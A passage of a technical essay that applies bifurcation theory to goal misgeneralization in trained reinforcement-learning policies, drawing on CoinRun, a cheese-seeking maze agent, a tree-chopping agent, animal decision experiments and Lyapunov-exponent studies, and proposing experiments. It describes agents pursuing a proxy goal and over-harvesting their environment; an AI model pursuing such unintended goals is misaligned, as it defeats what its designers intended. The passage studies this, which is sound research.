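The only fixed point is x = L, and it attracts every starting position. Leaving the coin's position out of the equation is a simplification, but the evidence supports it. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that the agent's rewards were nearly identical when they made the coin invisible. The policy fails because its attractor stays at x = L when the coin moves. A policy with the intended goal would have had an attractor that moved with the coin.

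Redefining the state doesn't produce a bifurcation. If we measure the agent's position relative to a coin at position c, the resting point is L − c. It shifts in proportion to the coin's displacement, but the number, type and stability of the attractors stay the same. Adding the score to the state doesn't produce a bifurcation either, because the score doesn't affect what the frozen agent does next. The bifurcation view is therefore false as a general claim about goal misgeneralization, with CoinRun and the cheese maze as counterexamples.

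But some policies, such as the robot-arm model π0.5, respond to both cues. As the cues move apart, such a policy may keep following one until they reach a critical distance, then switch to the other. Selection can favour controllers that work this way. In *Dynamics of Attention as Near Saddle-node Bifurcation Behavior*, simulated foragers that evolved in changing environments could develop networks close to a saddle-node bifurcation, which can hold a state for a long time but also leave it quickly.

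Responding to both cues isn't enough, however. Suppose an agent is drawn to the coin at c and to the end of the level at L, each with a force proportional to its distance:

dx/dt = a(c − x) + b(L − x)

The only fixed point is the weighted average (ac + bL)/(a + b), and it is stable for all positive a and b. As the coin moves away from the end, the agent stops between the two and never switches from one to the other. A bifurcation requires a nonlinear response, such as one in which distant cues lose their influence. The claim is therefore worth testing only for policies that learned both goals and whose response to each depends nonlinearly on the situation.

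### A bifurcation without a change of goal

CoinRun does contain something close to a bifurcation, at the end wall rather than at the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. The wall is the "min" in the equation above. Without it, the equation becomes x(k+1) = x(k) + v, which has no fixed point. Making the wall permeable therefore removed the attractor, although the policy was the same.

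Langosco and colleagues only compared a solid wall with a permeable one, so their test has no critical value. A graded version could use a wall that slows the agent by an adjustable amount R. If R is at least the agent's speed v, the agent stops. If R is smaller, the agent crosses a wall of thickness d in d/(v − R) steps. With v = 1 and d = 2, that is 20 steps at R = 0.9 and 200 steps at R = 0.99. The attractor disappears as R falls below 1, but an experimenter who stopped each run after 100 steps would put the threshold at 0.98.

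The agent's goal is still "move right" throughout. Training had also produced a critic, a second output that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning, and its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. If the agent had sought the states the critic rated highest, it would have stayed at the wall or turned back. So a bifurcation can happen without a change of goal. Goal misgeneralization can also happen without a bifurcation, as it does when the coin moves.

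### Does overharvesting trees produce a saddle-node?

Shah and colleagues describe a case that looks much more like the textbook examples. An agent earned reward by chopping trees on a 10-by-10 grid with room for 10 trees, and new trees appeared faster when more were standing. The agent learned continually, and the environment never restarted. At first the agent rarely chopped trees. As it got better, its reward rose, but then it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained, and the grid usually held six to nine trees.

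The resemblance to a pasture with one cow too many is obvious, and the published regrowth rule makes it possible to check. With n trees standing and n below 10, the probability that a new one appears in a given step is

r(n) = 0.3 ln(1 + n) / ln 11

with a minimum of one in a million. If we ignore that minimum and average over chance, the number of trees follows dn/dt = r(n) − h(n), where h(n) is the number of trees the agent chops per step. The outcome depends on the form of h, which Shah and colleagues did not measure directly.

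If the agent chops a fixed fraction of the standing trees, h = cn, the forest shrinks gradually as c rises. It settles at an average of about 4 trees when c = 0.05 and about 0.5 when c = 0.10, and it reaches zero at c = 0.125. At that point the forested and empty states meet and exchange stability in a transcritical bifurcation. If c falls again, the forest recovers along the same path.

If an agent instead chops at a constant rate H for as long as any trees remain, regrowth equals chopping at n = 11^(H/0.3) − 1 trees, and this equilibrium is unstable. The forest grows to its limit of 10 trees if it starts above this point and dies if it starts below. The tipping point is 1.2 trees when H = 0.1 and 3.9 when H = 0.2. At H = 0.3 it reaches 10 and merges with the stable forested state, both vanish, and the trees collapse to zero. This is a fold, but not the smooth saddle-node of the normal form,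 because the stable state sits at a hard upper limit.

A real agent probably falls in between, because it needs time to find a tree when few are left. A common formula for this in ecology is h = Cn/(k + n), where C is the top chopping rate and k is the number of trees at which the agent works at half that rate. With k = 3, the full forest collapses to nothing when C rises past 0.39. If C then decreases, trees reappear below 0.375 but stay scarce. The forest doesn't grow back to 10 until C falls to about 0.344, where the sparse state, with 1.8 trees on average, meets an unstable one and vanishes in a true saddle-node. Between 0.344 and 0.39, the outcome depends on the forest's history (hysteresis). If k is 2 or less, the smooth saddle-node doesn't occur.

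Shah and colleagues' example may well involve a fold, but the published data aren't enough to tell. It also differs in two ways from what the argument describes. The agent was still learning, so the parameter that changed was its own skill rather than a property of the environment. And the agent didn't switch goals when the forest collapsed, but kept chopping trees more effectively than before.

### Short episodes, grids, chance and discrete actions

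Attractors describe only long-run behaviour. Beer, in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, stresses the transient behaviour of coupled systems, and in Candadai and Izquierdo's experiment the input kept changing before the network could settle. Nasir and Zenati work with a flow map, which takes each starting state to the state a fixed number of steps later. If the policy and the environment are smooth, this map depends continuously on μ, so an episode of fixed length can show a steep change but not, strictly speaking, a jump.

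Varying episode length could test whether a bifurcation is responsible for a change in behaviour. Small differences grow exponentially near a basin boundary, so a change caused by a bifurcation should become steeper as episodes get longer. If the policy instead makes a single random choice at the start, the slope should stay the same.

A deterministic loop on a grid with finitely many states always ends in a repeating cycle, so it has attractors of a sort, but it has no slopes and hence no multipliers. Even if μ varies continuously, as a colour can, the policy's preferred action in a given square changes only at particular values of μ. An attractor can vanish at one of these values, but the normal forms don't describe how.

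Randomness can also smooth out an abrupt change. Many policies choose their actions at random with learned probabilities, and if randomness can carry the system from any state to any other, there is only one long-run distribution and no separate basins. Suppose that trees appear and fall at random, one at a time, at the rates given above, with constant chopping and the one-in-a-million minimum restored. In the long run, the grid is empty 2% of the time when H = 0.04, 50% when H = 0.06 and 94% when H = 0.08. The change is steep but smooth, and it happens far below the averaged equation's threshold of 0.3. At H = 0.2, a full forest survives in the averaged equation, but the random version loses all 10 trees after about 360 steps on average. With the minimum set to zero, an empty grid stays empty, and Shah and colleagues confirmed that the agent never recovered.

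Policies that pick the highest-scoring of a few actions are not smooth either, and they can bifurcate in ways that smooth systems can't. Consider a loop in which the policy presses a button whenever the state s is at least 1:

s(k+1) = 0.5s(k) + μ if s(k) < 1
s(k+1) = 0.5s(k) + μ + 1 if s(k) ≥ 1

Without the button, the state settles at 2μ, which is 0.98 when μ = 0.49. At μ = 0.51 it would settle at 1.02, but the policy presses the button, so the state climbs to 3.02. If μ then decreases, the state stays on the upper branch until μ falls below −0.5. This is a catastrophic bifurcation with hysteresis, like the fold in the pasture. But the multiplier is 0.5 on both branches, so the loop recovers from a small enough push as quickly just before the jump as anywhere else.

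## A worked model of an agent choosing between two goals

A policy that learned both the intended goal and the proxy might switch between them abruptly, provided it responds to them nonlinearly. The smallest smooth equation that behaves this way is the cusp model:

dx/dt = h + rx − x³

The state x describes where the agent is heading. When x is near +1, the agent is heading for the proxy; when x is near −1, for the intended goal; and when x is around 0, somewhere in between. The parameter h is the proxy's pull minus the intended goal's pull. The parameter r is how strongly the agent commits to a direction. The term rx pushes x further from 0, and −x³ keeps it from growing without limit.

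The cusp model here is an illustration and has not been fitted to a trained policy. It is a natural choice because many systems with two stable states reduce to it near the point where the second stable state appears. *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology* (2025) calls the cusp an "organising centre" for that reason.

### The two folds

The fixed points satisfy h = x³ − rx. An attractor can appear or vanish only where the slope of the right-hand side, r − 3x², is zero, which for positive r means x = ±√(r/3). Putting x = √(r/3) into the first equation gives

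h = (r/3)^(3/2) − 3(r/3)^(3/2) = −2(r/3)^(3/2)

and the other sign of x gives the same value with a plus. The folds therefore lie at |h| = 2(r/3)^(3/2). Between them there are two attractors, with an unstable fixed point in the middle that separates their basins. Outside them there is only one attractor.

With r = 1, the folds are at h = ±0.385. Suppose the environment at first favours the proxy, with h = 0.5, and then h slowly falls to −0.5 and rises again. The agent rests at these values of x:

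| h | x while h is falling | x while h is rising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.38 | 1.15 | −0.63 |
| 0.20 | 1.09 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | −1.09 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | −1.15 |
| −0.39 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| −0.50 | −1.19 | −1.19 |

As h falls, the agent keeps heading for the proxy long after the intended goal has begun to pull harder. Over the first 0.88 of the fall in h, x changes by only 0.56. Over the next 0.01, the proxy attractor merges with the basin boundary and vanishes, and x drops by 1.79. Raising h back to −0.38 doesn't undo this. The agent returns to the proxy only when h passes +0.385, so for every value in between, its goal depends on whether h came from above or below.

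An agent subject to disturbances would usually switch before the fold, because the push needed to move it from the proxy attractor across the basin boundary shrinks from 1 at h = 0 to 0.11 at h = −0.38. The recovery rate also falls towards zero near the fold.

The hysteresis in the table requires x to carry over while h changes. Most tests of trained policies reset the agent at the start of each episode and keep the environment fixed until the end. If every episode starts at x = 0.1, then dx/dt is initially h + 0.099, so the agent goes to the proxy when h is above −0.099 and to the intended goal when it is below. A plot of outcomes against h would show a jump at −0.099 whether h was raised or lowered between episodes. Both attractors exist on both sides of that value, so the jump is a basin crossing. To find the folds, an experimenter would have to change h during an episode or start episodes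 from many values of x.

### Commitment, and what a shift changes

When h is zero, the cusp model is the symmetric pitchfork equation, so as r rises past zero the agent gradually moves from the compromise at x = 0 toward one of the two goals.

The lecture notes *Self-organisation of Protein Patterns* (2020), which use the same h and r, point out that any nonzero h breaks this symmetry. A slight bias of h = 0.05, for example, is enough to make the agent drift smoothly towards the proxy as r rises. The attractor on the other side appears only at r = 0.26, in a saddle-node bifurcation far from where the agent is.

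If r is negative, changing h never produces a jump either. At r = −1, lowering h from 0.5 to −0.5 moves x smoothly from 0.42 to −0.42. Increasing r above zero moves the folds further apart, from h = ±0.136 at r = 0.5 to h = ±1.09 at r = 2, so a policy with a larger r can withstand a larger shift in h before its behaviour jumps.

Whether a distribution shift causes an abrupt switch therefore depends on which of the two numbers it changes. Consider an agent on a line with two goals a distance D apart. Each goal pulls the agent with strength z·e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance to that goal, so the pull of a distant goal is weak. The agent moves according to the sum of the two pulls. The policy has no memory, and x is the agent's position. While D is below 2, the agent rests at the midpoint. At D = 2 the midpoint becomes unstable in a pitchfork bifurcation, and at D = 3 the agent rests within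 0.04 of one goal or the other.

Moving the goals apart has the same effect here as raising r. If one goal pulls slightly harder, an agent that starts from the compromise ends up at that goal without jumping. So even if a policy responds to both the coin and the end of the level, moving the coin need not cause an abrupt switch. Gradually turning a yellow line red is a more promising experiment, because it should change h by weakening one goal's pull relative to the other's.

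### Animals approaching two targets

The cusp model leaves open why commitment should increase. Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin (2023), in *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making*, analyse a model in which it increases because the animal moves. The brain contains N units called spins, each either on (σ = 1) or off (σ = 0), divided equally among k targets. If p̂_i is the direction from the animal to the target that unit i represents, the energy of a pattern of activity is

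E = −(k v̄²/N) Σ_(i≠j) (p̂_i · p̂_j) σ_i σ_j

where v̄ is a constant speed. Patterns with low energy are more likely. The product p̂_i · p̂_j is the cosine of the angle between two targets, so groups of units support each other when their targets are less than 90° apart and inhibit each other when they are further apart.

The animal moves with velocity V = v̄ Σ n_i p̂_i, where the sum now runs over targets and n_i is the fraction of all units that are on and represent target i. With many units, the fractions follow

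dn_i/dt = 1 / [k(1 + e^(−2k v̄ V·p̂_i / T))] − n_i

where T is the amount of neural noise. This closes a loop, because activity sets the direction of movement, movement changes the angles to the targets, and the angles change how the groups interact.

Far from two equal targets, the animal heads between them. To test whether this heading is stable, Gorbonos and colleagues add a small sideways velocity ε and find dε/dt = −Aε, with

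A = 1 − (v̄²/2T) Σ sech²(k v̄ V·p̂_i / T) (n̂·p̂_i)²

Here n̂ is the direction perpendicular to the heading, and sech² equals 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on either side. The heading is stable if A is positive. As the animal approaches, the targets spread to its sides, so n̂·p̂_i grows and V·p̂_i shrinks, which raises sech². Both changes lower A, and the bifurcation happens at A = 0.

With v̄ = 1 and T = 0.2, the compromise heading becomes unstable when the angle between the targets reaches about 135°. Headings towards a single target become stable sooner, at about 109°. Between these angles, both kinds of heading are stable and the model has hysteresis. Gorbonos and colleagues place the turn where the compromise becomes unstable, but they note that it could happen anywhere in this region. Above a certain noise level, the region disappears and the bifurcation changes from catastrophic to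 gradual.

Real animals turn before the angle reaches 135°. The model can account for this if the brain exaggerates the angles between targets, replacing θ with π(θ/π)^ν. Most of the animals tested fit ν ≈ 0.5, which lowers the two thresholds to about 66° and 102°.

### The experiments

The model was built to explain experiments in virtual reality. In *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives*, Sridhar, Li and colleagues (2021) showed identical black pillars to 60 fruit flies and 156 desert locusts. Half of the flies and 57 of the locusts saw two pillars, and the rest saw three. With two pillars, most of the animals that chose one began by heading between them, then turned to one at random. Flies turned when the pillars were about 110° apart from their viewpoint, and locusts when they were about 90° apart. With three pillars, the animals first ruled out one of the outer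 pillars and then chose between the remaining two.

About 30% of the insects went straight to a pillar. Sridhar and colleagues attribute this to individual differences, such as a stronger exaggeration of angles or a preference for one side. To test for branching, they fitted a curve with a sharp turning point to the real tracks and to shuffled ones, then compared the fits. The branching was highly significant, but this comparison can't distinguish a true critical angle from a steep, smooth turn.

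A fly walking towards fixed pillars changes the angle it sees between them by moving, so that angle is a variable of the closed loop, not an external parameter. The complete loop of brain, body and position has the same attractors at the pillars throughout. Only the fast neural part bifurcates as the fly's position slowly changes.

The zebrafish experiment is a better analogy. Sridhar and colleagues let 198 fish follow two virtual fish that swam side by side at a fixed distance L. At small L a real fish swam between the two, and at large L it swam mostly with one of them. L is a true external parameter because the real fish could not alter it, and varying L changed where the fish swam in the long run, as the bifurcation view predicts for some policies.

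Other animals behave similarly, but the cause is less certain. *Contrast and luminance dependence of target choice and visual orientation* reports a comparable result for walking stick insects. Pigeons choosing between two gaps also fly down the middle before turning, but the turn may not mark the moment of decision, according to *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons*. A bird that steers by how fast the direction to its target changes gets no signal until it moves, and its reaction time adds further delay, so it may turn well after it has chosen.

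Different mechanisms can also produce the same paths. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish* reproduces key features of the zebrafish results with a model in which visual attention moves between the virtual fish. In *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026), the sudden turn again comes from a loss of stability, but the critical angle is larger when the bump of neural activity representing a target is wider.

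The two-target bifurcation is fairly robust, but a small change to the model can reorganise decisions among three targets. In *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size*, Strickland and Bernoff (2026) replaced point targets with circles that look larger as the animal approaches. With two circles, the path still splits in two, after a region where the compromise heading and the headings towards each target are all stable. With three, paths that have branched to the sides come back together, and without noise every simulated walker ends at the central target. By adding noise and adjusting parameters by hand, Strickland and Bernoff matched the flies, which chose the central pillar about half the time, but they could not match the locusts, which chose an outer pillar 71% of the time.

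### Bifurcations that engineers want

An agent that averages its goals can get stuck between them, so some engineers build a bifurcation into the controller to force a choice. In *From Vision to Decision*, Wang, Sebastián and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that feeds camera pixels to competing groups of artificial neurons, whose combined activity steers a robot. For two equal targets, they reduced the controller to one equation with a pitchfork bifurcation. The robot heads between the targets until the angle between them reaches a critical value, which depends on how steeply the neurons respond. The smallest critical angle they could obtain was about 124°, although the full controller turned at smaller angles in simulation. If one target looks larger, the pitchfork becomes the lopsided version with nonzero h, and a small difference in apparent size decides the choice.

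In ten flights with two symmetrical targets, a real quadrotor flew down the middle each time and turned at about the same place. In simulation, a simpler controller that added up a pull toward every target, each proportional to the target's distance, got stuck in two of three environments.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for being near the closest target. It always reached a target, but when the targets were about equally far away, it chose between them by their order in its input list. In a test of the training method, which list position the policy favoured seemed to depend only on the network's random initial weights. Shuffling the list at every training step reduced the bias but did not remove it. With symmetrical targets, the policy committed to the same one from the first step, even with noise, so in their words "no decision is actually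 taken". In the cusp model, this means h was never zero for this policy. Reordering the list could reverse its choice, but the policy had no compromise between the targets that could lose stability.

Amorim, Santos and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold Decision-Making Dynamics Adaptive to Physical Constraints and Changing Environment*, use hysteresis deliberately. Their simulated robots collect trash from two patches, and each robot's preference z follows

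dz/dt = −dz + uS(z) + b

together with a term that links it to the robot's position. S is a function that levels off at both ends, d is a damping rate, u is how strongly the robot reinforces its own preference, and b is the bias towards one patch. Near the neutral state this behaves like the cusp model with r = u − d and h = b, and for that simplified form they derive the same fold values, ±2((u − d)/3)^(3/2).

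When a robot finds too little trash for the distance it travels, b begins to shift in favour of the other patch. The robot leaves only once b passes the fold, so it doesn't switch back and forth with every change in how much trash it finds. The designers can adjust its persistence through u. When they lowered u from 1.3 to 1.05 for one of two robots, that robot switched patches first.

Two designs from October 2026 extend the idea to groups of agents. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments*, agents keep their normal speeds until the risk of conflict passes a threshold. This shared undecided state then becomes unstable, and the agents adopt different speeds. *Tunable Spatial Task Allocation with Application to Maritime Swarms* uses a bifurcation to select one of several tasks.

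These engineers want an abrupt choice because either every option is acceptable or a measured bias favours the better one. The same mechanism would be dangerous in a policy choosing between an intended goal and a proxy, because it would amplify a small bias left over from training into full commitment to the wrong goal.

### What a trained network would need

Either model applies to a trained policy only if feedback strengthens whichever goal is ahead. Sridhar and colleagues found that agents which only add up noisy directions to their targets do not reproduce the animals' branching paths. A network with memory could supply the feedback internally, as the spin model does, but one without memory would have to get it from the environment, as the agent on a line does when moving closer to one goal increases that goal's pull. The feedback must also level off, or the state would grow without limit.

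Feedback of this kind is possible in artificial networks. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) derives the cusp equation for a router, the component that distributes inputs among a network's specialised parts. The state is the load imbalance among those parts. The fold condition, 4μ³ = 27ε², is the one above with μ for r and ε for h. The model is simplified and covers only one component, and its state isn't a choice between goals.

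A trained network has thousands or millions of internal variables, so the cusp model also requires nearly all of them to settle quickly, leaving one slow quantity that determines which goal the agent pursues. The spin model makes a similar assumption, that neural activity settles much faster than the animal moves. Strickland and Bernoff suspect that the stop-and-go movement of locusts violates this assumption. A robot policy that plans several movements at once might violate it too.

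An experimenter could test the robot-arm model π0.5, which appears to contain both goals, by slowly moving the target object away from its old position and back during an episode, while recording where the arm was heading. If the movement changes h by enough while r stays positive, the cusp model predicts that the arm will switch goals at different object positions on the way out and on the way back. Any slow-reacting system would also show a gap between these switching points because it lags behind a moving object, so the experimenter would have to repeat the test at lower speeds. The gap should then shrink to zero if it comes only from lag, but not if the policy has two attractors and little noise.

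## What has been measured in trained policies

Nobody appears to have run that test on π0.5. But researchers have analysed another policy with two goals and measured how trained policies respond to small pushes and to changed environments.

### A mouse with two goals

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of their maze-running mouse. The cheese was always in the top right corner for the first version, and could be anywhere in a square region at that corner for the others, from 2 by 2 up to 15 by 15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the version trained with a 5-by-5 region. This mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

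They ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes, then kept the 5,239 in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the paths to the cheese and the corner diverged at some "decision square". The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, which is therefore the accuracy of always guessing "cheese". A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, was right 82.4% of the time. It used three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The greater each distance was, the less likely the mouse was to go to the cheese. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

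A perfect cheese-seeker would respond to the number of steps to the cheese and not to the straight-line distance, so the mouse seems to respond partly to how close the cheese looks. If so, each step towards the cheese may strengthen the cheese's pull and provide the feedback that commitment requires. Comparing different mazes gives only indirect evidence for this.

The regression can't show whether the mouse switches goals sharply or smoothly. Suppose that in every maze it goes to cheese at distance d with probability

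p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^((d − m)/s))

Suppose instead that each maze has its own sharp threshold c, because the walls differ, and that the mouse always goes to the cheese when d is less than c and never otherwise. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution with mean m and scale s, the share of mazes with c above d is exactly p(d). With one run per maze, the two accounts predict the same data, so adding more mazes wouldn't distinguish them.

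Running the policy twice in each maze would distinguish sharp thresholds from smooth probabilities. With m = 10 and s = 2, the mouse reaches cheese at distance 14 in 12% of runs under both accounts. But two runs in the same maze always have the same outcome if thresholds are sharp, and have the same outcome only 79% of the time if probabilities are smooth. Even a sharp threshold could be a basin crossing rather than a bifurcation, since the mouse always starts in the bottom left corner.

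### Inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues also looked for where the network represents the cheese's position. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. In eleven of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. This changed the mouse's preferred move at the decision square in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when it had the cheese in the same place. So the cheese's position influences this policy, unlike the coin's position in CoinRun.

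Editing a single number out of 32,768 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, even past the real cheese. But places far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing all eleven channels, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

The size of such an edit can vary continuously. Mini and colleagues tried several sizes and kept 5.5, which worked best in one maze. Plotting the mouse's destination against the size of the edit would show whether the destination switches abruptly, though the edit changes the policy and not its environment. In another experiment, they computed the difference in the network's activity with and without cheese. Subtracting this difference made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. The response to cheese may therefore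 level off, as the cusp model requires, but two settings are too few to establish its shape.

### Mapping attractors

To find bifurcations, one first needs a map of the attractors and basins at a single setting of the environment. Nasir and Zenati produce such maps with the finite-time Lyapunov exponent:

σ = (1/T) ln(S)

Here S is the largest factor by which the closed loop stretches a tiny separation between two starting states over T steps. If the separation grows from 0.001 to 0.02 in 20 steps, σ is ln(20)/20, or about 0.15. High values of σ often form ridges. A ridge may mark a basin boundary, where neighbouring starting states lead to different attractors, or a place where they lead the agent around different sides of an obstacle to the same goal.

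Their counts of where simulated runs end yield two scores for unintended attractors. The first, ASAS, adds up the peaks outside the goal region, ignoring small ones, and divides by the highest peak inside it. The second, TASAS, weights each peak in that sum by the share of new runs started there that never reach the goal. For example, if 100 runs end at the goal, 60 at place A and 40 at place B, ASAS is (60 + 40)/100 = 1. If every new run from A reaches the goal but only a quarter of those from B do, TASAS is 40 × 0.75/100 = 0.3.

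Nasir and Zenati trained agents in three gridworlds for 1,200 episodes and also tested ready-made policies for three continuous tasks:

| Task | ASAS before training | ASAS after training | TASAS after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a wall | 21.1 | 0.44 | 0.054 |
| Grid with scattered blocks | 515.8 | 0.83 | 0.055 |
| Grid with a U-shaped trap | 82.6 | 1.23 | 0.073 |
| Car escaping a valley | – | 0 | 0 |
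| Pendulum | – | 0 | 0 |
| Lunar lander | – | 3.90 | 3.90 |

In the U-shaped trap, both scores were still 1.98 after 750 episodes, so the agent was getting permanently stuck. By episode 1,200 it still lingered in unintended places but nearly always got out. Attractors seem to have disappeared as the policy's weights changed, while the environment stayed fixed. Small TASAS values are hard to interpret. Nasir and Zenati read 0.055 in the second grid as a minor but persistent trap, but 0.054 in the first as the absence of traps.

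The paper presents the lander as a policy with flaws that its reward would not reveal. The policy came from a public collection of high-performing policies, but the paper gives no reward score for it. The tests started the lander at rest from positions all over the screen, while a normal episode starts near the top. Some of the traps may therefore lie where the lander rarely goes. A change of environment could start to send it there, which would be a basin crossing.

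Nasir and Zenati also derive a stability guarantee for the pendulum, but it covers only tiny disturbances. Within a region around the upright position, σ was at most 0.7158 over 20 steps. The bound allows the separation between two runs to grow more than a millionfold, so it guarantees that they stay within 0.05 of each other only if they start within 0.00000003. In simulation, every run in the region converged on the upright position.

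Policies with memory also settle into attractors. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) let trained agents play the same maze or video game level repeatedly without erasing their memory between episodes. After a few episodes, the agent's behaviour and memory repeated in a stable cycle. When the researchers disturbed either the memory or the agent's position, the cycle soon resumed. Finite-time exponents over 1,000 steps were mostly negative for trained networks and positive for untrained ones.

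This supports treating a goal as an attractor, and the set-up could also reveal hysteresis. If an experimenter moved the goal slightly after every episode and then moved it back, the retained memory could keep the agent on its old route for a while in each direction. Li and colleagues varied the task, the network and the training method, but didn't vary an environment gradually.

### Sensitivity to the starting state

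*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the long-run counterpart of σ, for seven simulated tasks and three training methods. It measures λ by shifting the state by 0.0001 in each direction, tracking the resulting deviations for 1,000 steps, and rescaling them every 10 steps to keep them small.

Two methods, SAC and TD3, gave negative exponents in three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, so nearby runs converged. The third, Dreamer V3, gave positive exponents even in these tasks, so nearby runs diverged. All three methods gave positive exponents when controlling a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah". With no controller the exponent was zero, so the sensitivity came from the policies' effect on the closed loop.

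A policy can be both sensitive and successful. Dreamer V3 scored 973 out of 1,000 at keeping the walker upright with λ = 0.169, which means a small push grows tenfold about every 14 steps. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) measured policies for a simulated humanoid before applying its method for making policies more stable. The SAC policy for walking had λ = 0.19 and scored 920. A policy trained with another algorithm, PPO, was much less sensitive, with λ = 0.012, but scored only 28. Its low λ may be because a fallen humanoid is hard to disturb.

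A positive Lyapunov exponent at a single value of μ isn't evidence of a bifurcation, which is a qualitative difference between systems at neighbouring values. A walker may be chaotic at every friction level from 0.5 to 1.5 without its attractor ever changing in kind.

Finite-time exponents can also be positive when every attractor is stable. In the pitchfork equation with μ = 1, trajectories that start at 0.0001 and −0.0001 end near 1 and −1. Their separation grows 10,000-fold within 20 units of time, an exponent of 0.46. The exponent is large because the trajectories start on opposite sides of the boundary between the two basins.

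The exponent λ becomes useful when measured at many values of μ. At a stable fixed point, the recovery rate is −λ, so λ rises to zero as the system approaches a saddle-node bifurcation, where the attractor vanishes. The published studies perturb the state but keep the environment fixed, and they average over starting states, which would hide a difference between two attractors.

### Changing the environment of a frozen policy

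Researchers often test frozen policies in altered physics, but they usually measure the score. For example, *Extended Radial Basis Function Controller for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) varies quantities such as the mass of a cart from 50% to 500% of their training values and uses average reward as a proxy for stability. A lower reward doesn't show whether the policy has lost its attractor or just takes longer to reach it.

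Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, examined the basins of policies that steer the orientation or position of a rigid body, such as a satellite, to a target. Without retraining the policies, they made the actuators deliver 0.5 to 1.5 times the commanded motion, or rotated its direction by 5° to 40°. They then examined in detail 55 combinations of policy and actuator error for which standard methods of estimating the basin fell short. In all 55, every sampled start within the tested region still reached the target. The largest multiplier they estimated at the target, with or without actuator errors, was 0.873, which is below 1.

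Tariq and colleagues estimate a basin of attraction with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall at every step until the system reaches its target. In 21 of 32 cases with rotated actuators, the function computed for the original system no longer fell everywhere it should, so it no longer guaranteed stability. The starting points they sampled in those cases still converged, so losing the guarantee doesn't show that the attractor was lost.

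The range of errors may also have been too narrow to produce a bifurcation. An actuator that delivers 1.5 times the commanded motion is like the shower at μ = 1.5, where the multiplier is 0.25. The shower doesn't lose stability until μ = 4.

The closest thing to a bifurcation in a frozen controller comes from Cyranka, Church and Lessard's *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023). They tested a pendulum controller that was a short learned formula rather than a neural network. In its training simulator, which advances time in steps of 0.05 seconds, the pendulum reached the upright position from all 100 starting angles they tried. When they halved the time step, or kept it and changed how the simulator approximates motion, some starting angles led to a permanent swing instead. They proved with computer assistance that such swings exist at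 the original time step with the changed approximation, and at time steps of 0.01 seconds and below with both approximations.

The time step can vary continuously between 0.05 and 0.025, so if the swing is absent at one end and attracts nearby states at the other, a bifurcation must occur in between. But the 100 runs all started at rest and could have missed a swing with a small basin of attraction, and the researchers tested only a few time steps. The swings also exist at a time step of 0.001, where either simulator should be close to a real pendulum, so the coarse training simulator may have hidden the flaw. In any case, swinging forever is a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization.

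On the pendulum, changing the approximation at the original time step lowered the formula's average score from −150 to −703, but a deep neural network's score barely changed, from −149 to −138. Cyranka and colleagues found no stable swings with this network. They proved that a deep network balancing a pole on a cart has repeating cycles, but these cycles also occur in its training simulator.

### The deciding experiment

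An experimenter could test whether a policy's change of goal is a bifurcation by freezing the policy and varying one feature of its environment in small steps. The maze mouse is a good subject because its network is public and it already pursues both goals. It sees the maze as a colour image, so the experimenter could fade the cheese gradually until it is invisible. This should weaken the cheese's influence on the mouse without moving anything in the maze. In the first runs, the mouse should always take its most probable action, so that randomness doesn't affect the result.

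At each setting, the experimenter would start the mouse from many squares, turn off the rule that ends an episode at the cheese, and record where it settles. Longer runs would show whether those places are attractors or only temporary stops. With 100 settings, 500 starts and 1,000 steps per run, this takes 50 million steps, a quarter of the number used to train the network. A classifier can estimate the basins between the sampled starts. In *Constrained Attractor Selection Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Turner and Mann (2020) trained one to predict which of two attractors an oscillator would reach, so they didn't have to simulate every start to the end.

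The experimenter then tests for hysteresis by fading the cheese during a run, letting the mouse settle after each small change, and finally bringing the cheese back without resetting the mouse. A similar test may be easy to run on walking robots. *Gait-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Phase Curriculum for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that stands, walks and runs as its commanded speed rises and falls between 0 and 3 metres per second. If nothing outside the policy sets the gait, one could compare the speeds at which it changes gait as the commanded speed rises and as it falls.

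Recovery rates need a different subject, because a mouse on a grid can't receive an arbitrarily small push. A robot arm can. The experimenter would nudge the arm slightly once it has settled, measure how fast it returns, and repeat this at each setting. The possible explanations then predict different results:

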